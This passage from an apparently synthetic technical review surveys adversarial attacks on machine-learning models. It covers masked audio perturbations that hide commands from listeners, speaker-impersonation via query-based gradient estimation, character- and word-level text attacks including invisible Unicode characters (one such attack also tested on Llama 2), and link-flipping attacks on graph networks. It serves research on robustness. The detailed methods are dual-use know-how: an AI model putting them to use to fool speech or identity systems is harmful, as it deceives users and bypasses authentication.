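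Keeping to the thresholds made the attack much harder. Schönherr and colleagues measured the word error rate against their target sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack. After 500 steps on speech, the error rate was 2% without thresholds, 16% when the change could exceed them by 30 dB, and 93% when it could exceed them by only 10 dB. With up to 5,000 steps and target sentences short enough for the recording, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded even when the change could not exceed the thresholds at all.

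Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss itself. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser with an encoder and a decoder, by minimising

ℓ_net(x + δ, y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

The first term falls as the recogniser gets closer to the chosen sentence y. The second is the average amount, over all frequencies, by which the change δ exceeds the masking threshold, counting any frequency where it stays below the threshold as zero. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 40, 30 and 20 dB, and the change reaches 35, 33 and 20 dB. Only the second is too loud, by 3 dB, so the average is 1 dB.

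Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, so the attack has two stages. The first finds a quiet change that produces the sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The second removes the cap on amplitude and adds the masking term. Every 20 steps, α rises if the attack still works, and every 50 steps it falls if the attack has failed. The attack produced exactly the chosen transcript for all 1,000 recordings that Qin and colleagues tried.

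### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones, and gave each person 20 questions of one type. They excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers. Listeners could replay the clips, which came from 100 of the attacked recordings.

| Question and answer | Unaltered clips | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
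| Does this clip contain any noise? Yes | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? The original | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? Yes | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The first question is closest to a real attack, because a victim would not have the original for comparison. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, although a test with about a third of 80 people could easily miss a small difference. On the second question, which asked for a direct comparison, listeners told the masked clips from the originals somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. Two-thirds of listeners heard noise in clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose changes had averaged −31 dB on DeepSpeech.

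*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) warns that online listening tests are weak evidence that a change is inaudible, because researchers can't control the participants' hearing or equipment. Poor headphones would probably make an attack seem less audible than it is. The paper recommends testing in a soundproof room with controlled headphones, as Schönherr and colleagues had done.

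Thirty listeners compared several versions of nine speech, music and birdsong clips with the originals, rating each version from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded three listeners who failed the built-in checks. Versions that used hearing thresholds to mask the changes scored significantly higher than versions that didn't, but listeners usually rated the original even higher, so in most cases they could still hear the changes. The masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original, for only one clip, which was birdsong.

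A transcription test can show that people still understand the words after an attack, but it can't show that they notice nothing, because people can hear noise and still understand every word. In a separate test, Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered speech. The word error rates were 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody wrote down the hidden command. In the vocal-mask study, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the human word error rate was 7% on clean clips and 10% on clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, while DeepSpeech's rate rose from 13% to 49%. The human comparison is weak because each of the seven participants transcribed only one type of clip.

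### Sounds that must survive a room

The masked examples that did so well in Qin and colleagues' listening test all failed when a simulator added room echoes. They then averaged the loss over many randomly generated rooms and allowed a louder change. This attack produced the exact target sentence 63% of the time in simulated rooms it had not been trained on, but every listener heard noise. Adding the masking term lowered the success rate to 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. The masking step also worked for only 81% of the examples, because the rest lost their robustness during this second optimisation.

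In this round, listeners reported noise in only 6% of the unaltered clips, compared with 19% before. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner by contrast. If so, the percentages depend partly on what else people hear in the same session, and figures from different studies are not strictly comparable. The researchers never played these examples through a real loudspeaker.

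Other tests of sounds made to be played over the air gave similar results. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested six sounds, each on 25 people. The researchers told listeners that a phrase was hidden in the sound and offered eight choices. For five of the six sounds, only one or two people picked the right phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), listeners heard the sounds from a loudspeaker. Most noticed something wrong with the recording: 72% heard noise and 15% heard speech in the background, while about 13% called it normal audio. Even after a second listening, they made out only 3.68% of the commands.

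Masking does not always work as well as it did in Qin and colleagues' first test. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated the original files as clean 82% of the time and the masked adversarial examples only 36%. Attacks limited by L2 distance still did much worse. In *SirenAttack* (2019), 38.5% of 200 native English speakers found the altered clips a little noisy and 10.5% found them noisy.

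### Decibels compared with listeners' ratings

Loudness is a reasonable guide to what listeners notice as long as the type of added sound stays the same. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that listeners rated speech with added noise more highly as the noise got quieter. A single figure is less reliable for comparing different types of change.

In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020), 30 people compared pairs of clips made before and after a masking step. They found the adversarial changes less audible after masking, although the changes had more energy. Schönherr and colleagues measured a similar mismatch. When they reduced the amount by which the change could exceed the hearing thresholds from 20 dB to zero, the average SNR of the successful examples fell from 21.8 to 19.4 dB, which suggests more noise. But the average amount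 by which the change actually exceeded the thresholds also fell, from 5.5 to 3.1 dB, which suggests that less of the noise was audible.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the conventional distance measures on a classifier of one-word commands. They attacked it with a universal sound for each command and had 18 people judge the results. They concluded that the measures are not a reliable guide to what people perceive. This conclusion applies to relatively large changes, because they chose universal sounds after changes made for individual recordings seemed clearly inaudible in their first trials.

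*On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, a page of sound samples, notes that researchers conventionally accept changes below −32 dB, although people can easily detect them at that level. It also scores each sample with a proposed new measure. A clip at −25 dB scores −9 dB on the new measure, while a clip at −32 dB scores −7 dB, so the two measures rank the clips in opposite orders. SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning* describes a later version of the study with 36 participants. In a statement from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo said the problem remains open and that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

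The largest comparison used music. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate how similar 18,000 altered ten-second clips sounded to the originals. The rank correlation between SNR and the ratings was only 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings. When listeners instead chose the more similar of two altered clips, the correlation was 0.26. On this second test, the best existing measure, which compares features a music model extracts from the clips, reached 0.44. A model the researchers trained on such judgements reached 0.65.

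These low correlations probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary attacks. The researchers applied six types of simulated change, including pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%. After a speed change, the altered waveform no longer lines up with the original, so SNR counts the huge difference between them as noise even if the music sounds much the same. SNR would probably match what people notice better on a set that contained only added noise.

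Amplitude caps are no more consistent. *WaveGuard* (2021) reports that earlier attacks limited the largest change to 100 or 400 units on the 16-bit scale. It describes a change of 500 units, or 1.5% of the largest possible value, as "fairly perceptible". A cap of 400 is only a fifth lower, so it seems unlikely to guarantee that listeners won't notice the change.

### Automatic speech-quality scores

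Some recent papers instead use automatic scores such as DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS. These come from neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a recording, usually from 1 to 5. They suit attacks that rebuild the whole recording. In 2026, for example, Liao and colleagues changed a speech model's internal features and turned the result back into sound. The new waveform may differ from the old one at every sample, so limiting how much each sample can change would be of little use.

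Liao and colleagues' altered speech scored only slightly lower than clean speech, at 2.95 against 3.07 on DNSMOS, 3.53 against 3.71 on NISQA and 3.59 against 3.76 on UTMOS. Ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs indistinguishable and found no significant distortion in 92% of the altered clips they heard alone. It is hard to know how close 86% is to the result for identical clips, because Liao and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers heard a difference between those. Listeners in Qin and colleagues' test did so 15% of the time.

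A quality score has a different weakness from a decibel limit. It measures whether a recording sounds like good speech, so a clear recording of a slightly different voice could score well. The minimum score also matters. When Liao and colleagues compared their attack with others, they accepted any setting that scored at least 2.5 on all three scales, well below what clean speech scores. They acknowledge that automatic scores can't fully measure what people notice and call for larger listening tests.

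An attacker can also fool the network that scores speech quality. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) shows that small changes to a recording can shift the predicted quality, and that adversarial training cuts the shift by more than half. A high score is therefore weak evidence of quality if the attack optimised that score.

### Text that readers can still understand

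Readers can see most edits to a text, so researchers usually test whether people still understand it. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 600 news items to crowd workers, and at least three people labelled each one. The classifier had labelled all the originals correctly, but it mislabelled the half that the HotFlip attack had altered. The workers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the clean items to 85.71% on the altered ones.

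This is good evidence that the edits rarely change an item's topic, but nobody asked the workers whether they noticed the edits. At HotFlip's average rate of about 4%, an item of 200 characters has about eight changes. A moderator would probably notice eight odd misspellings, even if they could easily tell that the item was about sport.

Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Changing "mood" to "mooP" and changing "now" to "not" each take one edit, but only the second produces a different word and may reverse a sentence's meaning. HotFlip guards against this by banning edits that produce known words, but the ban is separate from the distance measure.

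Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, makes the opposite mismatch possible. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same in most fonts but have different numbers. Unicode also contains characters with no width, which a program receives but a reader can't see, and control characters that change the order in which letters appear on screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used such characters to attack language systems. Adding one invisible character to a text gives it an edit distance of 1 from the original, but the two look identical.

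An attack that uses invisible or look-alike characters is much harder to notice than HotFlip's misspellings at the same edit distance. It is also easier to remove, because a program can delete the invisible characters and replace the look-alikes before the text reaches the model. The replacement needs some care, since Cyrillic letters are normal in a Russian name.

Attacks that replace whole words have the most trouble preserving meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to judge the output of two published attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms. The new words often changed the meaning or broke the grammar. When the researchers tightened the similarity rules to match people's judgements, the attacks succeeded far less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found few adversarial examples under their own strict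 rules for word replacement.

### Statistics in place of an observer for graphs

Nobody can check a graph with thousands of nodes by eye, so in addition to setting a budget, Zügner and colleagues restricted Nettack to changes that pass two statistical tests.

The first test concerns degrees, meaning the number of links each node has. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α), so most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Nettack estimates α from the n nodes that have at least d_min links:

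α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the two sets of degrees pooled together. It then compares how well the data fit two separate values of α and one shared value:

Λ = 2 · (log-likelihood with separate values − log-likelihood with one value)

Λ grows as the two degree distributions diverge. A conventional test at the 5% level would report a significant difference only if Λ were above about 3.84, whereas Nettack requires Λ to be below about 0.004. Even for two sets of degrees drawn independently from the same distribution, Λ would exceed Nettack's limit 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose such a strict limit because someone looking for tampering would rather investigate many false alarms than miss a real case.

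However, the limit is less strict than a reader might expect from the 95%, because the original and altered graphs share nearly all their links and so are not independent samples. Changing a few links in a graph with thousands barely affects the estimate of α, so Λ starts very close to zero.

The second test concerns features, such as the words in a scientific paper. Removing a word is always allowed. To test an added word, Nettack links any two words that occur together in some paper of the original graph. It then calculates the chance of reaching the new word by picking a random word from the paper being changed and moving to a random word linked to it. The new word passes if this chance is more than half the highest chance any word could have.

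Suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which occurs with 10 other words, and "results", which occurs with 1,000. A word linked to both would have a chance of ½ · (1/10 + 1/1,000) = 0.0505, so the limit is about 0.025. A word that occurs only with "bayesian" has a chance of 0.05 and passes, while one that occurs only with "results" has a chance of 0.0005 and fails, because appearing alongside such a common word is weak evidence that it belongs. For papers on neural networks, the words Nettack picked included "probabilistic" and "inference" with the tests, and "david" and "efforts" without them.

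Both tests check that the altered graph looks statistically normal, but neither checks whether a node still belongs to its original class. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out that an attacker could rewire a whole graph without changing its degree distribution. If the links A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B, every node keeps the same number of links. Repeating such swaps can replace all the original connections.

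### When the budget changes the right answer

A node may have only two or three links, so even a small budget can replace its whole neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues asked how often this would change the node's most probable class. That is hard to determine in a real network, so they generated graphs from known rules.

Each training graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. To resemble the Cora citation network, the researchers linked two nodes of the same class with a probability of 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with a probability of 0.15%. The nodes' features also differed between the classes, by an amount the researchers could vary. Because they knew the rules that generated the graphs, they could calculate the more probable class of any node from its features and links. No classifier with the same information can be more accurate on average.

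Under these rules, each link to a node of class A multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. If a node has three neighbours in A and features that favour neither class, the odds are 4.2³, or about 74 to 1, in favour of A, ignoring the slight evidence from missing links. Three added links to nodes of class B make the odds even. A fourth makes B 4.2 times as likely as A, so a network that then switches to B is giving the best available answer.

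The researchers linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the more probable class changed. The first column gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses features alone.

| Accuracy from features alone | One link added | Three links added | As many as the node had | Two more than the node had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.8% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
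| 68.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 83.4% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 92.6% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 99.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The last column matches the budget in Nettack's main experiments. When the links carry most of the information, spending that whole budget on links to the other class changes the correct class of almost every node, so some of the "errors" in attack experiments may not be errors. This problem nearly disappears when the features alone are enough to classify a node.

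Graph networks also made the opposite mistake, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. They often kept their original answer after the evidence had come to favour a different one. In one setting, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to a weak attack and 11.4% of its measured robustness to Nettack. Combining the network's predictions with the known labels of neighbouring nodes reduced the first figure to 20.9%. On the real Cora-ML network, half of the nodes with a single link kept their predicted class through more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness there too, but they can't measure it without knowing the true rules.

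Gosch and colleagues also found genuine adversarial examples within the same budgets, in which the network changed its answer although the more probable class had stayed the same. Counting only these examples left the ranking of the models largely unchanged when the attack was strong, but could change it considerably when the attack was weak.

Gosch and colleagues define the right answer by the evidence in the graph, but a false citation doesn't change what a paper is about, and fake friendships don't change whether someone is a fraudster. An attack that changes the evidence can do real harm even if the best possible classifier would also be fooled. But such an attack isn't evidence of a flaw specific to neural networks, and a better network that sees only the altered graph could not be expected to resist it.

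The objection is weaker for attacks with smaller budgets. On their largest graph, for example, Geisler and colleagues changed at most a quarter of the target's links. A typical node in the synthetic graphs had about four links, so a quarter would be one link. Adding one link changed the more probable class for at most 14.3% of nodes.

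## Attacks without gradients and what they cost

The number of queries an attacker needs without the model's parameters depends mainly on how many different changes they have to try.

Estimating the gradient one audio sample at a time takes about 16,000 queries for a second of audio. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech ran for up to 5,000 steps, which would take about 80 million queries with this method, or about three months at ten queries a second. An attacker who has the model's parameters would need 5,000 forward and backward passes.

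A small graph is much easier to search. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, so an attacker who wants to flip one link at a chosen node has only 2,809 options and can try them all. Keeping the best flip and repeating the search takes about 14,000 queries for five links. Trying every combination of five links would take about 1.5 quadrillion. An attacker who may flip links anywhere in the graph has 3.9 million options for the first flip alone.

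Even 2,809 queries may be hard to make, because the attacker must change the real graph, look at the new prediction and undo the change each time. If the owner retrains the model on the altered graph, testing each change requires a training run. Nettack avoids this by using a surrogate model to compute the exact loss after each flip.

### Estimating a gradient from random directions

For audio, an attacker can do much better than measuring one slope at a time. They disturb all the coordinates at once in a random direction u, scaled by a small number σ, and then disturb them in the opposite direction. The slope of the loss f along u is approximately

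[f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ

Multiplying this slope by u gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging estimates from several directions improves it. Each direction takes two queries.

The toy classifier from earlier has slopes (2, −1, 0.5). Its slope along the direction (1, 1, −1) is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives the estimate (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Its slope along (1, −1, 1) is 3.5, which gives (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). The two estimates average to (2, −1.5, 1.5). Two of the three numbers are wrong, but all the signs are right, and a gradient-sign attack uses only the signs.

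With three coordinates this saves no queries, because measuring the slopes separately also takes four, but with long inputs it saves many. If the attacker uses 25 random directions, and so 50 queries, on a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about √(25/16,000) = 0.04. It still points slightly uphill, because each direction enters the average with whichever sign raises the loss. A short step along the estimate changes the loss about 4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, but the estimate takes only 0.3% of the queries needed to measure the full gradient. The attacker needs more steps but far fewer queries overall, as long as the loss is fairly smooth.

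All of this depends on seeing scores. An attacker who sees only the model's answers must first find the boundary between two answers. In the toy example, they could start with (0.2, 0.1, 0.4), which gets a "yes", and (0, 0.3, 0.2), which gets a "no", and repeatedly halve the distance between them. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. At the boundary, small random disturbances change the answer about half the time, and averaging the ones that do gives a rough idea of which way the boundary faces. But each of those queries returns only a yes or a no, whereas a score would also give the size of the change.

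### Spoken commands and whole phrases

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients to attack a small convolutional network that recognises single spoken words. The algorithm starts with copies of one recording, each with different random noise added. In every round, the attacker queries the network for each copy's score for the target word. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm makes each new copy by mixing the audio samples of two parents and occasionally adding a little more noise.

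Alzantot and colleagues took 500 one-second clips, 50 for each of ten words such as "yes" and "stop", and tried to get every clip classified as each of the nine other words. Within 500 rounds, 87% of the 4,500 attempts succeeded, and the median time was 37 seconds. When any wrong word counted as a success, every attempt succeeded. The noise affected only the eight lowest bits of some of the 16-bit samples, so no sample changed by more than 0.8% of the largest possible value.

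The number of queries is the number of rounds times the population size, which the paper doesn't state. If the population were 20 copies, 500 rounds would take 10,000 queries, which is many for a choice among ten words but a tiny fraction of 80 million.

In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips without knowing the original word or the attacker's target word. They gave the original word 89% of the time, the target word 0.6% of the time and some other word 9.4% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues report no figures for unaltered clips, so it's unclear how many of the wrong answers were due to the noise. They also didn't ask whether people noticed the noise.

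They used a genetic algorithm partly because they mistakenly believed that an attacker could not backpropagate through the step that turns sound into frequencies. Carlini and Wagner backpropagated through this step at about the same time. The result still matters for an attacker who cannot backpropagate because they have no access to the model's parameters.

Whole phrases are harder, because every character has to be right. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech in two stages. According to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, a genetic algorithm first ranks altered recordings by their CTC loss for the target phrase. The attack then refines the best candidate by estimating the gradient of the loss at 100 randomly chosen audio samples. Each estimate takes about 100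 queries and leaves out more than 99% of the samples in a one-second clip.

Taori and colleagues' attack produced the exact phrase only 35% of the time, but its transcripts were on average 89.25% similar to their targets, which suggests that the search usually got close and then failed on the last few characters. Carlini and Wagner, who used the gradient, had succeeded on every attempt against DeepSpeech, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

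The attacker also needed more than a transcript. Computing the CTC loss of a phrase requires the probability of every character in every frame, unless the system returns the loss itself. A dictation service that returns only its best transcript provides neither. The attack therefore shows what an attacker can do without the model's parameters when the system's outputs are unusually detailed.

### Imitating a speaker in a few thousand queries

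Speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, suits a query-only attacker better because there are few possible answers and many systems return a score for each enrolled speaker. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked systems with five enrolled speakers. These systems pick the speaker with the highest score but reject the recording if that score is below a threshold. The attacker started with a stranger's voice, which the system rejected, and tried to make it pass as a particular enrolled speaker.

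At each step, Chen and colleagues estimated the gradient from 25 random directions and their opposites, which took 50 queries. They moved every sample up or down according to the sign of its estimated slope, as in projected gradient descent. No sample could change by more than 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives averages for two systems, neither of which is a neural network. One summarises each voice as a short vector called an i-vector, and the other uses a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a combination of bell curves fitted to the speaker's sounds.

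| System and speakers | Steps | Queries | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector, same gender | 32 | 1,600 | 14 minutes | 98% |
| i-vector, different genders | 140 | 7,000 | 62 minutes | 100% |
| GMM, same gender | 31 | 1,550 | 3 minutes | 100% |
| GMM, different genders | 45 | 2,250 | 5 minutes | 98% |

On the i-vector system, attacks across genders needed more than four times as many queries as same-gender attacks, presumably because the voices differ more to begin with. Results were similar on a third system, which does use a neural network.

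The attacker also has to know the threshold score for accepting a voice, which the system doesn't output. Chen and colleagues estimated it by setting a provisional threshold slightly above the stranger's score and altering the voice until it reached that threshold. They then repeated this with higher thresholds until the system accepted the voice. For a true threshold of 1.45, they estimated 1.47. This took about ten minutes on the i-vector system, in addition to the attack itself, but the estimate can be reused for many attacks on the same system.

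Chen and colleagues chose gradient estimation after it clearly outperformed particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of candidates moves towards the best solutions found so far, in a trial. An attacker without the model's parameters can therefore still benefit from using gradients, though these are approximate and estimating them takes queries. The method also worked on a commercial service that returned scores, using about 2,500 queries on average. For a service that returned only its decision, they switched to adversarial examples made on another model.

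Listeners didn't find the quiet changes especially suspicious. Of 108 people whose answers passed an attention check, about 20% heard noise in these clips and 11% heard it in unaltered ones. In another test, 161 people judged whether two clips came from the same person. They answered yes for 64.9% of pairs in which one clip had a quiet adversarial change, and for 53.7% of unaltered pairs from one speaker. The test is better evidence that the changes didn't disguise the voice than that people can reliably recognise it, because listeners were so unsure about the unaltered pairs.

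### Ranking words by altering them

A text classifier usually depends heavily on a few words, and an attacker can find them by removing or changing words and watching the classifier's scores. Ji Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug (2018), as Huq and Pervin describe it, scores each word in two ways. It compares the classifier's output for the text up to and including that word with its output when the word is left off. It then does the same for the text from that word to the end. This takes about 80 queries for a 40-word news item. The attack then misspells the words with the highest combined scores.

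Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight text datasets. It lowered accuracy by an average of 68% for a recurrent classifier that reads whole words and 48% for a convolutional one that reads characters. The difference makes sense because a word-level classifier treats almost any misspelling as an unknown word, so it hardly matters which letters the attacker changes.

TextBugger, which Jinfeng Li and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a white-box version and a query-only version. The query-only version first finds the sentences that most affect the classifier's answer, then the most important words in them. For each of those words it tries five changes and keeps the most effective one: an insertion, a deletion, a swap of letters, a look-alike character or a word with a similar meaning. For a review of ten 20-word sentences, an attack that works through two sentences and changes six words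 takes 10 queries to rank the sentences, 40 to rank the words and 30 to try the changes, or 80 in all.

The white-box version uses the gradient to rank the words and then tries the same five changes. In this example, the gradient would save only the 50 ranking queries. In one review that Huq and Pervin reproduce, the attacked words were "Unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak", which a person trying to hide a negative opinion might also have picked. Li and colleagues report that the query-only version fooled a commercial sentiment service on every film review they tried.

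Genetic algorithms work on text too. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues used one to replace words with others of similar meaning, using a language model to discard replacements that didn't fit the context. In an example from Huq and Pervin's survey, a classifier labelled a review that used "terrible" three times as negative with 78% confidence. The attack changed the three words to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and also replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although its meaning was still negative.

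Charmer, a 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, searches for single-character edits on newer models. It first places a test character at each position and measures the loss, then tries the whole alphabet at only the most promising positions. A text of 200 characters has 401 positions, including the 201 gaps before, between and after the characters. If the attacker keeps 20 positions and the alphabet has 70 symbols, one edit takes about 401 + 20 × 70 = 1,801 queries. Trying every symbol at every position would take about 28,000.

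In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on BERT with sentences from film reviews, Charmer's success rate was 4.84 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's. It also worked on Llama 2, a much larger language model. Without the gradient, Charmer narrows its search by testing positions before letters, but it still needs many more queries than DeepWordBug.

### Learning which links to flip

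For an outsider attacking a graph classifier, the main difficulty is the number of possible links. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai et al., 2018) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program picks one node and then another, and adds or removes the link between them. It gets a reward if the target model then gives a wrong answer, so it needs only the model's final answers. Picking the nodes one at a time also makes the search smaller. On a graph like Cora-ML, the program chooses twice from about 2,800 options instead of ranking all 3.9 million pairs.

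Most of the queries are used to train the program. Once trained, it can propose flips for targets it hasn't seen before, much as a trained generator can disturb new recordings. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning for an attacker who sees only the model's answers, a genetic algorithm for one who also sees confidence scores, and gradients for one who has the parameters. Attackers with less access make up for it by searching longer.

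### A baseline that never consults a model

In May 2026, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* ran the same tests on seven attacks across six graphs. The study took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to tune the models and 98,960 to test the attacks. Each attack could flip between one and five links at a target node. Every experiment used 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the widest margins, ten with the narrowest and ten chosen at random.

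Six of the attacks use a surrogate, usually a GCN. The seventh, L1D-RND, is a deliberately simple baseline that uses no gradients, surrogate or queries. At each step it adds or removes a link with equal probability. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and chooses the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and chooses the one with the highest influence score, which is the sum of the absolute feature values of a node and its neighbours. When the nodes are papers described by the words they contain, this score is a word count.

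On undefended networks, the baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks on homophilic graphs, with an average rank of 6.27. In these graphs, linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. The table gives the share of target nodes misclassified on Cora after two links are flipped, without retraining. FGA, the fast gradient attack, flips the link with the largest gradient on its surrogate model.

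| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 53.9% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 43.1% |
| Nettack | 49.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| FGA | 46.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| L1D-RND | 22.5% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 41.6% |

GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA are graph networks that combine neighbours' features differently from a GCN. Apart from the baseline, the three attacks in the table all used a GCN as their surrogate. PR-BCD was the strongest when the target was also a GCN, but its success rate fell by 11 to 18 percentage points on the other networks, where Nettack beat it and FGA did no better than the baseline. Results varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little, but gradients from a surrogate were clearly less useful when the target was a different kind of network.

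The baseline may have done poorly on the GCN because it tends to choose well-connected nodes, and a GCN gives their links less weight. For a target that has three links before the attack, a new link to a node with 99 links would have a weight of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for a new link to a node with one link.

The ranking of attacks nearly reversed on two networks of Wikipedia pages, which are heterophilic graphs, meaning that linked nodes often belong to different classes. FGA had the best average rank on the undefended models, 1.92, and the baseline came second with 2.33. Nettack fell from first place to second-last. An attack's performance on citation networks is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other graphs.

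### When simple changes beat optimised ones

The baseline did best against defended networks. In 45 combinations of defence, homophilic graph and budget, it caused the most errors in 19 when the attacker changed the graph after training, and in 18 when the network trained on the changed graph. Most of these results came from tests against GRAND, where the baseline caused the most errors in 26 of 30. GRAND randomly drops nodes' features during training and teaches the network to give consistent answers despite the missing features. The table shows misclassification on Cora without retraining.

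| Attack on GRAND | One link | Two links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 34.1% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Nettack | 12.7% | 30.0% | 51.7% |
| FGA | 11.9% | 14.4% | 36.8% |
| PR-BCD | 14.4% | 21.7% | 33.9% |

The choice of links still matters. L1D-RND beat completely random flips in 84% of settings, and on GRAND its advantage averaged 13.4 percentage points. A version that only added links to well-connected nodes was sometimes even stronger. The researchers hypothesise that such nodes distort the mixing of features, and that defences built against optimised attacks may not work against simpler changes. This doesn't hold for every defence. The baseline came last against GCN-Jaccard, which removes links between nodes with dissimilar features before training, and against ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, two networks designed to be less sensitive to bad links.

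These results don't show that gradients are useless against GRAND, because the surrogate-based attacks computed their changes on an undefended network and so had the wrong gradients for the defended one. The researchers also ran PR-BCD directly against defended models and found only marginal differences, which counts in the baseline's favour. But they didn't test attacks designed around the way each defence works. The baseline does establish a minimum for how vulnerable a network is. If a defended network fails on 72% of nodes after five crude changes, its better record against Nettack is little evidence that it is safe.

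### Well-connected nodes and large graphs

None of the attacks worked well on nodes with many links. On the homophilic graphs, they caused errors on only 5% to 28% of these nodes, even without a defence. The next table averages the results of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four undefended networks.

| Links at the target node | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
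| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline isn't perfectly steady, and the figures for nodes with 10 or more links vary widely between runs, but the overall pattern is what averaging over neighbours would produce. The benchmark also allows at most five flips, fewer than Nettack's original experiments allowed for nodes with that many links.

Many earlier studies chose their target nodes by margin or at random. Also including nodes chosen by their number of links lowered the attacks' success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. Tuning the target network changed the success rate by between −16 and +19 points, depending on the attack and the network, so comparing attacks tested on differently tuned networks can easily rank them in the wrong order.

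Gradients can make graph attacks fast. On Cora, flipping one link at each of 50 targets took FGA 0.36 seconds in total and Nettack 19.7 seconds, while the baseline took 0.17 seconds. On PubMed, which has seven times as many nodes, FGA took 14 seconds and Nettack seven minutes. But FGA stores a number for every pair of nodes, which would have required more than 100 GB of memory on a citation network of 169,343 papers. Nettack fitted in memory but took about 21 minutes to flip one link at one node.

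Only three of the seven attacks finished the tests on this larger graph within the 120-hour limit: the baseline, PR-BCD and SGA. The researchers could test them on only two networks, with a single split of the data. SGA was the strongest throughout. Without retraining, it caused errors on 37% of targets with one flip and 59% with five on a GCN. On GraphSAGE, the figures were 41% and 71%. The baseline, which used no model, reached 37% on the GCN and 35% on GraphSAGE with five flips. It beat PR-BCD in eight of ten tests on GraphSAGE, so a surrogate's gradients helped SGA a great deal but PR-BCD hardly at all.

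## Using one model's gradients against another

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradient may be able to use another model's. Suppose they choose a small change δ on a surrogate. The target's loss then rises by about

δ · ∇J

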